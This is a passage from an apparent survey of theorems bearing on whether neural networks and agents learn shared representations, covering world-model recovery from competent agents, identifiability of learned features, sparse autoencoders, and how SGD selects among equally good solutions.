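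If the robot picks its first move at random, the observer looks for the k at which red becomes more likely than blue. This works only if δ is below 0.5, because a robot that always tossed a fair coin would achieve at least half the best possible chance of success and reveal nothing. For N tries, the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P)L/N] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

For the door and 100 tries, the two theorems give these bounds:

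| δ | Agent that never randomises | Agent that may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| 0.2 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| 0.4 | 0.059 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | No guarantee |

Cifuentes suggests that the weaker guarantee makes sense because an agent can randomise instead of learning exactly which option is better. That can't explain the gap in the first row, because an optimal agent randomises only between equally good options, so that gap must come from the methods of proof.

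The same guarantee holds if the agent receives only partial information about the state, or even none. Suppose the robot is in a dark building where every room seems identical, and it uses its knowledge of the door only to choose whether to press the red or blue button. If it then wanders at random with no time limit, it will eventually try the right door 100 times. It won't know when this happens or whether it got through, but its chance of success is the same as before.

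Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the true states, which the agent can't see, so it has to know the true probabilities to choose well. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent for which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the building. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities one could recover in that case. The result might also fail if there were a penalty for taking too long, since wandering at random would no longer be the best policy.

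This limits how much the extension supports the universality hypothesis. Someone who wants to know whether learners discover a hidden variable, such as temperature, can't assume that the learners are already competent at goals stated in terms of it.

### What competence leaves open

None of these theorems shows that training produces competent agents. As Richens and Everitt point out, training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but the agent can't do so if its data are compatible with several. Richens and colleagues regard it as a strength that their theorem holds for any architecture and training method, since it rules out every way of building a general agent without a model. Their theorem supplies half of a selection theorem. The other half would be a proof that training produces agents competent at every goal in a large class or, as the experiment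 suggests, at most of them.

The theorems also don't establish what form the model takes inside the agent. A robot could store a huge list of goals with the right first move beside each one. Its entries for the door would switch from blue to red at k = 30, so the list as a whole would determine the probability, but no part of the robot would represent 0.3. Richens and colleagues note that a network's policy depends on its internal activity, so the activity must encode the model, but this is true only of its activity across many goals. While the network handles one goal, its activity may encode only the first move for that goal, so a researcher who looked there for the door's probability might not find it.

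Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Interpretability researchers usually test for use by altering a representation and checking whether behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this test may be circular, because the 2024 theorem implies that an agent that responds consistently to such changes must already have a causal model. The warning applies to a proof that assumes consistency, but researchers who find consistency by experiment have learned something about the network, including which part of it carries the information.

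The theorem also has a version for agents with mistaken beliefs. If an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model. This version assumes that the agent has a model and shows only how to recover it.

The results are strongest on translation. Natural latents come with a proof that a translation exists, but the 2025 paper gives a procedure for finding one. An observer could find the door's probability with about seven questions by halving the range of possible values of k each time. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transitions, so at seven questions each, the full table would take about 14,000 questions. The size of each question is a problem, because the formal goal lists every acceptable order of successes and failures, and 100 tries have about 10³⁰ possible orders.

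Cifuentes proved that, for agents that don't randomise, much simpler goals are enough, ones that each offer a choice between only two sequences. For example, an optimal robot would rather aim to get through the door once (a 30% chance) than to fail four times in a row (24%), but would rather aim to fail three times in a row (34%) than to get through once. These two choices show that the probability of getting through is between 27.6% and 31.8%. As the sequence length n grows, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n.

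The main obstacle for the universality hypothesis is that the theorem takes the states as given. Any two optimal agents that can handle the 100-try goals must contain estimates of the door's probability that differ by at most 0.092, twice the bound for one agent. This agreement is real, but it depends on the categories "at the door" and "through the door", which the observer supplied in the questions. In the gear example, one observer could describe the states by speed and temperature, and another by their sum and difference. The theorem applies equally well to both descriptions, so it doesn't show which pair of variables the agent uses.

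An abstraction also leaves details out, whereas an agent competent at goals about every state has to know about every transition. If the states included the positions of a gear's atoms, the theorem would imply that the agent has a model of the atoms. Agents could ignore most of these details if their goals never depended on them. In Wentworth's repaired theorem, for example, the forecaster who only ever sees one ticket price needs to remember just one bit. To derive shared abstractions from competence, one would therefore have to show that different agents face tasks that depend on the same few features of the world.

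The same condition applies to people. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI with the same ability would need similar knowledge. The doctor and the AI would agree about causes, but only for the variables that both their tasks involve. The theorem also takes variables such as diseases and symptoms as given.

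## Must models that make the same predictions represent the world alike?

The theorems about capable agents take the states of the environment as given, so they do not establish which variables an agent uses to describe those states. Research on identifiability concerns how far a model's behaviour determines these variables. A model is identifiable if its predictions fix its internal variables, up to a stated class of transformations. For example, a weather model's predictions might fix its temperature variable except for whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The theorems about natural latents also assume equal predictions, but most identifiability results concern networks of a particular form, which allows much more concrete conclusions.

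### Why data alone do not reveal the factors

Suppose sensor readings depend on two independent factors, a gear's speed and its temperature. A network receives many readings but never the factors. Whether it can recover the factors depends on how the sensors mix them.

If each reading is a weighted sum of the factors, the factors can be recovered as long as at most one of them has a normal distribution. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates this result, due to Comon, and the fact behind it: two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is normal. In all other cases, a wrong unmixing can be detected because its outputs depend on each other. With two normal factors of equal variance, however, the sum and the difference are also independent, so the original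 factors cannot be identified from the data.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the guarantee generally fails for nonlinear mixtures. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be reversibly scrambled in infinitely many ways that make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged. A world built from the scrambled factors would produce the same data, so no method that uses only the data can tell the two worlds apart.

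One such scramble takes two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. It first converts each factor to the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution. It then takes the sum and difference of those values, divides both by √2, and converts the results back to the 0-to-1 scale. Factors of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.82 and 0.82, while factors of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.50 and 0.97, so changing only the second factor changes both new variables. Like the original factors, the new variables are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

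Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known factors, using six methods designed to separate those factors. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to tell without labels which models had separated the factors well. They leave open that separation can work, but only if the learner has built-in preferences for some solutions over others and the data suit those preferences.

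This is weaker evidence against the universality hypothesis than it may seem, because networks with the same inductive biases could all learn the same mixture of the true factors. They would then have matching representations without having found the factors themselves.

### When only a linear map is left

A network that predicts labels reveals more about itself than one that only models its inputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied networks that give label y the probability

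p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Here f(x) is the network's last representation of the input x, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is a list of M weights for the label y. Many image classifiers have this form. So do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives every label the same probability as the first for every input. For any two labels a and b, the denominators cancel in the ratio of their probabilities, and taking logarithms leaves

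f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)).

Each pair of labels gives one such equation. Choose M pairs whose differences are linearly independent in both networks, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and write the differences as the columns of two matrices, L and L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so

f′(x) = A f(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

Because the matrix A doesn't depend on x, a single invertible linear map turns one network's representation into the other's for every input, whatever the architecture of the earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement for M independent differences the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 labels, which language models easily have. GPT-2, for example, chooses between about 50,000 tokens, and its last representation has far fewer dimensions.

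For a two-dimensional case, let s and t be a gear's speed and temperature on suitable scales, and let two networks label each gear "safe", "fast" or "hot":

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the gear | (s, t) | (s + t, s − t) |
| Weights for "safe" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Weights for "fast" | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Weights for "hot" | (0, 1) | (½, −½) |

When s = 1 and t = 2, both networks give the three labels scores of 0, 1 and 2, which become probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Their predictions match for every other gear too. It was already clear that a network can mix speed and temperature without changing its output. The theorem shows that the representations of networks with the same predictions can differ only by linear mixing. For instance, no network of this form with a two-number representation could make the same predictions if its two numbers were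 s and t². Without the label "hot", there would be only one equation, and the networks' second numbers could be unrelated.

A linear probe can still recover temperature from either network. But the map can mix two concepts into one direction, so a researcher can't infer from equal predictions which directions, if any, stand for single concepts.

Identical predictions don't fix distances either. Suppose another network stores (10s, t) and divides its weights for s by ten. In the first network, a gear at (0, 0) is 1 away from a gear at (1, 0) and 2 away from one at (0, 2). In the new network those distances are 10 and 2, so the gear's nearest neighbour changes. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore get low scores on both neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment, the measures behind most of the evidence on how far trained networks agree.

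### Assumptions that separate the concepts again

A theorem can show that a learner recovers individual concepts only if the data has some structure that mixing the concepts would destroy. An extra observed variable, such as the time of day, can provide this structure. Suppose speed and temperature are independent normal variables. Both have a variance of 1 in the morning, and in the afternoon the variance of speed rises to 4 while that of temperature stays at 1. The covariance between their sum and their difference equals the difference of their variances, so it is 0 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon. A learner that looks for variables that are independent at each time of day can therefore reject the sum and difference.

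*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) extends this idea to nonlinear mixtures. A network learns to distinguish real pairs of a reading and its extra variable from pairs matched at random. With unlimited data, its hidden units recover the separate factors, each up to an invertible function of that factor alone. This result requires the extra variable to affect the factors' distributions strongly and in sufficiently different ways.

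Class labels can play a similar role. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) compare classes that involve different concepts. Zebras have stripes and horses don't, so comparing the two can separate stripes from what the animals share, such as hooves and manes. Separating hooves from manes takes other classes, such as cows and lions. The paper gives one guarantee for any pair of classes and, if the classes differ enough overall, another for every concept that varies between them. Identifying concepts that don't vary between classes requires a further assumption of sparsity. The theorems don't assume particular types of concept or particular equations linking concepts to observations. Some concepts can still be recovered when the classes aren't diverse enough to separate them all. Condensation similarly separates concepts that bear on different sets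 of questions.

Sparsity means that only a few of many concepts are present in any input. Suppose speed and temperature are rarely both non-zero. Most inputs, such as (3, 0) and (0, 2), then lie on one of two lines, which give the directions of the two concepts. If we instead describe inputs by the sum and difference of speed and temperature, (3, 0) becomes (3, 3), which has two non-zero numbers instead of one. A learner biased toward few active features will therefore use speed and temperature rather than their sum and difference.

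This is the principle behind sparse autoencoders. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that no two combinations of at most K features produce the same activity if the overlap between any two feature directions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is below 1/(2K − 1). The limit is about 0.14 for up to four features active at once, and about 0.01 for up to 50. Under this condition the code is unambiguous, meaning that anyone who knows the directions can in principle identify the combination of features from the activity. The paper also gives conditions under which one type of sparse autoencoder finds the directions, and it distinguishes an unambiguous code from one whose features each have a single meaning.

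*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, two autoencoders that both reconstruct the activity with little error must have nearly the same features. But the autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features across random seeds, so either they were not accurate enough for the theorem to apply, or the network's activity doesn't meet its assumptions. The second explanation is plausible, because recovering the true features can require strict conditions. In the analysis of *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), sparse autoencoders fully recover the true features when those features are so sparse that usually only one is active at a time. Otherwise, some features can shrink or vanish. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers cases where the number of features is unknown, but it also requires a limit on how many each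 input contains.

All these theorems assume that the world consists of separate factors and give conditions under which a learner can find them. According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), most recent methods for aligning representations or extracting concepts implicitly make the same assumption, that learning reverses the process that generated the data. The theorems and methods therefore partly assume the discreteness that the universality hypothesis claims. If the world had only a continuum of equally good descriptions, there would be no true factors to recover.

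### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained networks almost never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that models with nearly equal predictions need not have representations that are nearly related by a linear map.

Whether networks with nearly the same predictions must have similar representations depends largely on how one measures the closeness of their predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p′) over the labels, weighted by the first network's probabilities p. It gives little weight to labels to which the first network assigns very low probability, whereas the derivation of the linear map uses the ratios between the probabilities of all the labels. Suppose two networks both assign a probability of 99.8% to "dog"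 for the same photograph. One splits nearly all the rest by giving "wolf" 0.1999% and "toaster" 0.0001%, and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence is only 0.015, but the logarithm of the ratio of the "wolf" probability to the "toaster" probability is 7.6 in one network and −7.6 in the other.

Nielsen and colleagues built a general construction from this weakness. In two dimensions, the weights for the labels are arrows of equal length pointing in different directions around a circle. Each image's representation points closest to the direction of its label's arrow. A second network has the same arrows but assigns them to the labels in a different order, and each image moves with its label. An invertible linear map can stretch or flip the circle but can't reorder the arrows around it, so with a suitable reordering no linear map relates the two representations. As the arrows grow longer,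 both networks assign almost all the probability to the same label for every image, and the KL divergence approaches zero. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations, which is 1 when a linear map relates them exactly, stayed at 0.001 or below.

It follows that, on data with one label per input, two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10. In one network, the representations of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, and in another they lay between those of cars and horses. The networks had almost the same test loss, and the correlation between their representations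 was 0.55. But the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so the networks did not make nearly the same predictions.

Models with close predictions do have similar representations if one measures closeness differently. The 2025 paper defined a distance based on how much the differences between log-probabilities vary. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between suitably transformed representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity. With 1,000 dimensions, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.0005. Even with two dimensions, the CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for the bound to be informative.

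A simpler distance appears in the follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. For each input, one subtracts the average score from the scores of all the labels and compares the results between the two networks. The squared distance d² is the sum of the squared differences over the labels, averaged over the inputs. The mean canonical correlation is then at least

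1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the scores in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. With M = 2, μ = 4 and d² = 0.8, the correlation must be at least 0.9. A direction that hardly affects the scores makes μ small and the guarantee weak.

KL divergence can limit this distance too, but only if both networks give every label a probability of at least some positive τ. Then d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens as labels, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. The bound therefore guarantees that d² is below 1 only if the divergence is below about 0.00000004. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the dependence on τ is close to the best possible, so a better proof would not improve the bound much.

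They tested the difference by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher", using either KL divergence or squared logit distance:

| Dataset | Student's objective | Accuracy on labels | Correlation with the teacher's representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic | Logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |

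On a third dataset, of bird images, the teacher also learned attributes such as the colour of the crest. The KL students classified the birds well, but a linear probe could identify the attributes from their representations only slightly more often than chance. The probe recovered much more of this information from students trained on logit distance. On the synthetic and bird datasets, those students were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so part of their advantage may come from an objective that is easier to train on. Even so, the KL students show that a network can do the teacher's task well without a concept that the teacher has.

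Representations may still agree for reasons unrelated to these bounds. In an experiment with synthetic data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar predictions and representations, even where the theorem gave no guarantee. Roeder and colleagues had also found that representations came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

### Learners that match co-occurrence

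"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" contains an argument that does fix distances. Huh and colleagues imagine a world that is a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image and a writer turns it into a text, with different events always producing different images and different texts. A contrastive learner learns to distinguish pairs of images that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random.

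The evidence that a pair occurred together is its pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability of drawing a and b from the same short stretch of time. If lightning and thunder each make up 10% of the observations, a random pair would combine them, in a given order, 1% of the time. If nearby pairs do so 4% of the time, their PMI is log 4, or 1.39. The learner judges a pair by the inner product f(a)·f(b), and the ideal learner makes this equal to the PMI plus a constant. Since each event has exactly one image and one text, the probabilities are the same for both, and a learner trained on texts arrives at the same table of inner products, apart from the constant.

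The constant cancels when one calculates distances:

|f(a) − f(b)|² = PMI(a, a) + PMI(b, b) − 2 PMI(a, b).

Ideal learners of images and texts would therefore agree on every distance, as the Platonic hypothesis requires. Their representations could differ only by a rotation or reflection and a shift. A rotation can still mix speed with temperature, so agreement on distances doesn't single out individual concepts.

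As a check using real data, Huh and colleagues compared colour representations learned from how often colours occur together in images with colour representations learned from text. Both roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception.

Real images and texts lose information, and Huh and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that two models will therefore align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. They also assume that the world is smooth enough for some representation to match the PMI exactly. This assumption fails in a world where two events never occur close together, because their PMI is minus infinity, which no inner product of finite vectors can equal.

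A less obvious assumption is that every learner pairs observations by the same rule. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (2022) points out that whoever chooses how to make pairs implicitly chooses the kernel, the table of similarities that the learner approximates. Many image learners, for example, pair two altered copies of one photograph. If one learner's copies differ in colour and another's don't, their ideal representations will treat colour differently. Any agreement between learners may therefore be partly due to engineers using similar alterations.

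A more recent attempt at a proof depends heavily on how observations are paired. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to give paired observations similar representations while keeping the representations varied. Its main theorem, as Li (2026) describes it in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, is that if every observation determines the state of the world and the best representation is unique up to rotation, then different kinds of input lead to one shared representation, up to rotation. Li objects that this uniqueness condition fails when the two observations in each pair show the same state.

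Suppose the world has three equally likely states and the representation is a single number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One network could assign the states 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and another 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. Both networks always give two views of the same state the same number, so both achieve a perfect score, but their representations are uncorrelated. The range of representations that achieve a perfect score grows quickly with more states and dimensions.

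The three-state example is easy to check, and it defeats the theorem on that reading. If the pairs instead join different states, the theorem can hold, but someone has to show that the best representation is unique. Li adds that the experiments behind the paper use captions, which don't determine the whole scene. Only this objection also applies to the argument from co-occurrence, where nearby events usually differ.

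### How the results fare against the six requirements

| Requirement | Linear identifiability | Recovery of separate concepts | Contrastive learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any architecture, but the same labels and size of last layer | Data that fit the assumed process | One pairing rule and inputs that lose nothing |
| Selection | Assumes equal predictions | Mostly assumes ideal or very accurate learning | Assumes ideal learning |
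| Use | Follows from the diversity condition | Not addressed | Only for judging pairs |
| Individuation | None, since concepts can mix | Yes, under the extra assumptions | None, since concepts can mix |
| Translation | One matrix | Usually a separate rescaling of each concept | A rotation or reflection and a shift |
| Human match | Not addressed | Only if the factors are human concepts | Not addressed |

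Linear identifiability tells us more about whether a network uses what it represents than the theorems about natural latents or capable agents do. The network computes its output directly from its last-layer representation, f(x), and the diversity condition ensures that changing f(x) in any direction changes the ratio between the probabilities of at least two labels. The last layer therefore can't store information that doesn't affect the output. This doesn't extend to earlier layers, where interpretability researchers look for most features and circuits. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for those layers as an open problem.

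Translating between two networks also takes little data. With M = 1,000, their representations of 1,000 suitably varied inputs are enough to calculate the whole matrix, without any concept labels.

The requirement that models make the same predictions is the main limit on what these theorems can explain. A vision model and a language model don't predict the same labels, so linear identifiability cannot account for any similarity between them. It doesn't apply to people either, because they have no known layer that scores a fixed list of labels as these models do. Theorems about recovering concepts could connect networks with people, but only by assuming that human concepts are among the factors that generate the data. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), for example, models text as generated by human-interpretable concepts and examines whether a network that predicts the next token recovers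 them. A positive result would show that networks can recover human concepts from data generated by those concepts, but researchers would still have to establish that real data is generated this way.

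## What has been proved about the solutions that training selects?

The results on identifiability show that networks can make the same predictions but represent their inputs differently. Which of these equally good solutions a network reaches depends on its training, and several theorems describe how. These theorems are the closest thing to selection theorems for neural networks, although most cover small or simplified networks.

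### How noise picks one solution

Most networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD measures the error on a few training examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The steps are noisy because a few examples don't represent the data exactly.

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, show the effect of this noise in a network with two weights. The network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, and must learn to return x. The labels are x plus random noise. All weights with ab = 1 are equally good, such as 1 and 1, or 2 and ½. Gradient flow, an idealised training method with infinitely small steps and no noise, would stop at the first such pair it reached. In the experiments, SGD quickly reached ab = 1, but then drifted along these solutions until a and b were both close to 1 or both close to −1.

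A short calculation explains the drift. Let g be the slope of the error on one example with respect to the product ab. A step of size η changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga, so

a² − b² becomes (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²).

Every small step therefore makes the two weights more equal in size. Because the labels are noisy, g is not zero on individual examples even when ab = 1. With the step size of 0.01 used in the experiments, the difference between a² and b² halves about every 1,700 steps. This effect disappears as the steps become infinitely small.

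For larger networks, researchers approximate the effect by adding a term to the average loss. The term is η/4 times the average squared length of the gradient that SGD uses at each step. In the two-weight network, when ab = 1 and each step uses one example, this average squared length is 4(a² + b²), which is 8 for weights of 1 and 1, and 17 for weights of 2 and ½.

### A perfect match between linear networks

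In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) apply this approximation to deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices. The trainable matrices sit between two fixed ones that stand in for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, and one network's inputs can be an invertible linear transformation of the other's. But both must learn the same labels, which are a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise.

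Most solutions with the lowest loss don't match across networks, because one layer can stretch its output in any direction and the next can undo this. Ziyin and Chuang proved that the lowest-loss solutions with the smallest average squared gradient do match. Any layer of one network and any layer of the other give the same inner products between the representations of inputs, up to one overall scale factor. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) between the two layers is therefore 1, and their representations differ only by a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.

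The match comes from a trade-off. The gradient for a layer's weights grows with both the activity entering the layer and the error signal coming back to it. Stretching the activity in one direction increases that activity but reduces the error signal. The best balance does not depend on the fixed matrices, the number of layers or the form of the input.

For example, suppose two-layer networks have to reproduce a gear's speed and temperature from equally noisy labels. The first network receives both in standard units. The second receives speed in a unit that makes its numbers four times as large. The table shows how much each hidden layer stretches the two quantities, relative to standard units:

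| Network and solution | Speed | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| First network, smallest gradients or smallest weights | 1 | 1 |
| Second network, smallest gradients | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Second network, smallest weights | 2 | 1 |

In the solution with the smallest gradients, the second network's arrangement of gears is just an enlarged copy of the first's. Weight decay instead favours the solution with the smallest weights, which halves the speed numbers in each layer rather than dividing them by four in the first. The hidden layer then still depends partly on the unit of speed, so the two networks' arrangements don't match in this model under weight decay.

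Ziyin and Chuang list five other ways to break it:

- Training by gradient flow preserves differences between the networks' starting weights.
- A network may get stuck at a solution that doesn't have the lowest loss.
- One network's inputs may contain information that the other's lack.
- The networks may learn differently transformed labels.
- The loss may curve so sharply around the matching solution that SGD's steps can't settle there.

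The condition on labels seriously limits the theorem's support for the Platonic hypothesis, because vision and language models usually learn to predict different things. Ziyin and Chuang argue that their mechanism differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed, since all the competing solutions compute the same function. Their result shows that noise can produce agreement without the other causes, but not that it does so in large networks, which engineers usually train with weight decay. The theorem also describes the best solutions under an approximation to SGD, but doesn't prove that SGD reaches them.

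Even when networks match, what they share may reflect the labels more than the world. In the model that Arditi and colleagues analyse, the first layer stretches each direction by the fourth root of the variance of its label noise. If the noise in the speed labels had 16 times the variance of the noise in the temperature labels, the layer would stretch speed twice as much as temperature. Their trained networks closely matched such predictions. Replacing each weight matrix with a product of two matrices also led SGD to a different solution, although the network could still compute exactly the same functions.

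### When the starting weights or the objective decide

The linear autoencoders that Shi and colleagues studied have the same ambiguity as the two-weight network. If an encoder multiplies a number by a and a decoder multiplies the result by b, every solution with ab = 1 reconstructs the number perfectly. Gradient flow keeps c = a² − b² at its starting value, so training ends with

a² = (c + √(c² + 4))/2.

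A run that starts with c = 1.5 ends with a² = 2, and one that starts with c = −1.5 ends with a² = ½. The theorem extends this formula to matrices. Each run's random starting weights determine its pattern of stretching, which is why more data did not make the distances agree.

Like weight decay, using the same matrix to encode and decode makes the runs' representations more alike. So does starting with very small weights, which makes c almost zero. With unlimited data, the median ratio of the encoder's largest squared stretch to its smallest was 4.66 under plain gradient descent (the theory predicted 4.67) and 1.033 with weight decay. Weight decay helps here because both runs receive the inputs in the same form. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, the inputs can come in different forms, and weight decay preserves some of that difference.

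Their other theorem concerns learners with different contrastive objectives. Both learn how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. With one objective, called InfoNCE, the inner product of two representations follows the logarithm of this ratio. With the other, the spectral contrastive loss, it follows the ratio itself. After scaling all representations to unit length, a squared distance D in the first learner becomes

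2(1 − e^(−D/(2t)))

in the second, where t is a constant in the objective called the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. They stay in the same order, but the largest is now 2.2 times the smallest instead of four times. This is why, with enough data, the two learners agree on the order of all distances while their CKA settles below 1. The argument by Huh and colleagues that ideal learners agree on every distance therefore also requires the learners to share an objective.

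For their tests on ordinary networks, outside the theorems' assumptions, Shi and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a large set of small images. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances after rescaling, as in the linear autoencoder. But several predictions failed, including these:

- Small starting weights should have made runs trained with momentum agree reliably at 250,000 images, but they worked less well than weight decay.
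- Under gradient flow in the last layers, small or balanced starting weights should have produced reliable agreement on distances with both 25,000 and 250,000 images. This happened in only one of the four cases.
- For networks with different contrastive objectives, the best increasing function removed a median of only 15% of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit between their distances. Under the theorem it would remove all of it.

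### Neurons that turn towards the label

None of these theorems covers a network with nonlinear neurons. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for SGD itself in a two-layer network whose neurons pass on only positive values. The label is one particular weighted sum of the inputs, without noise.

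Suppose a network receives standardized speed and temperature as inputs and must output the speed. Two neurons are enough, one for positive speeds and one for negative speeds. A network with four neurons could instead use the directions (½, 0.87) and (½, −0.87) and their opposites. Each neuron would then respond to a mixture of speed and temperature, but their outputs can still combine to give the exact speed. The loss is zero, so SGD would never leave this solution if it started there.

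Tsikouras and colleagues proved that when SGD starts from sufficiently small weights, with high probability every neuron turns almost exactly towards the label's direction or its opposite, and the network learns the label as accurately as desired. The theorem requires normally distributed inputs, enough training examples and small enough steps, but not weight decay.

While the weights are tiny, the network outputs almost nothing, so its error nearly equals the label. For normally distributed inputs, this error pulls each neuron along the label's direction on average, wherever the neuron points. The part of its weights along that direction grows exponentially, while the rest barely changes. If the two parts start equal and the first grows a thousandfold, the neuron ends up within 0.06 degrees of the label's direction. The harder part of the proof shows that the neurons stay aligned as the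 network's output grows to its full size.

The starting weights still affect how much each neuron contributes to the output. If two neurons point the same way, but the part of the starting weights that grows during training is twice as large in one, that neuron ends up contributing about four times as much. A researcher who compared two runs neuron by neuron would find different contributions but the same two directions. In this network, SGD separates speed from temperature without any penalty on mixing them. It does so because the label is speed alone, so the choice of label determined which concept the network learned.

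### One direction for each concept in a language model

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, ask why language models often represent a concept as a single direction. In their simplified model of text, every next token corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts. "Queen" and "king", for example, might differ only in gender, as might "woman" and "man". A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open.

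Suppose a context establishes that the next word refers to a woman. The probability of "king" should then be zero, but the network's formula can only approach zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the difference between the weights for "queen" and "king", and between those for "woman" and "man". Jiang and colleagues proved that if the context representations stay fixed, these differences become parallel in the limit, whatever their starting values. If the context representations are also trained, and all the vectors start at right angles with equal lengths, the difference between the female and male contexts becomes parallel to them too.

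Identical predictions would only guarantee that two networks' representations are related by a linear map, so gradient descent constrains the representations further. But the proof covers only the part of the training task that involves one concept and the contexts that determine it. In simulations of the wider task with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between a concept's difference vectors was at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In the language model LLaMA-2, the vectors for matching concepts aligned more closely than those for different concepts, though much less closely than in the simulations.

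The choice of concepts is also an assumption. In the earlier example of two shared bits, S and R, one could replace R with whether S and R match and lose no information. If the contexts determined that concept instead of R, the same proof would give it its own direction. The theorem can explain why a model has a direction for gender only if the text contains contexts that determine gender.

### Features that follow from a symmetry

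A symmetry in the task can limit a network to a short list of possible features. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proved this for networks whose output stays the same when a group of transformations, such as rotations, acts on the input.

Suppose 12 sensors sit around the rim of a gear, and a unit's output should not change when the gear turns by one sensor position. The unit multiplies each reading by a complex number, adds the results, and responds to the size of the total. The argument then takes three steps:

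- Turning the gear by one position has the same effect as moving the weights round by one position, so the moved weights must compute the same function as the originals.
- For such a unit, two sets of weights of the same total size compute the same function only if one is the other multiplied by a complex number c of size 1.
- After 12 moves the weights are back where they started, so c¹² = 1.

Only 12 values of c satisfy this, and each gives weights that form a wave with a whole number of cycles around the rim. Apart from differences in the wave's size and starting point, there are therefore only 12 possible sets of weights for the unit, which proves discreteness in this case. The waves resemble the circular features that researchers have found in networks trained on modular addition.

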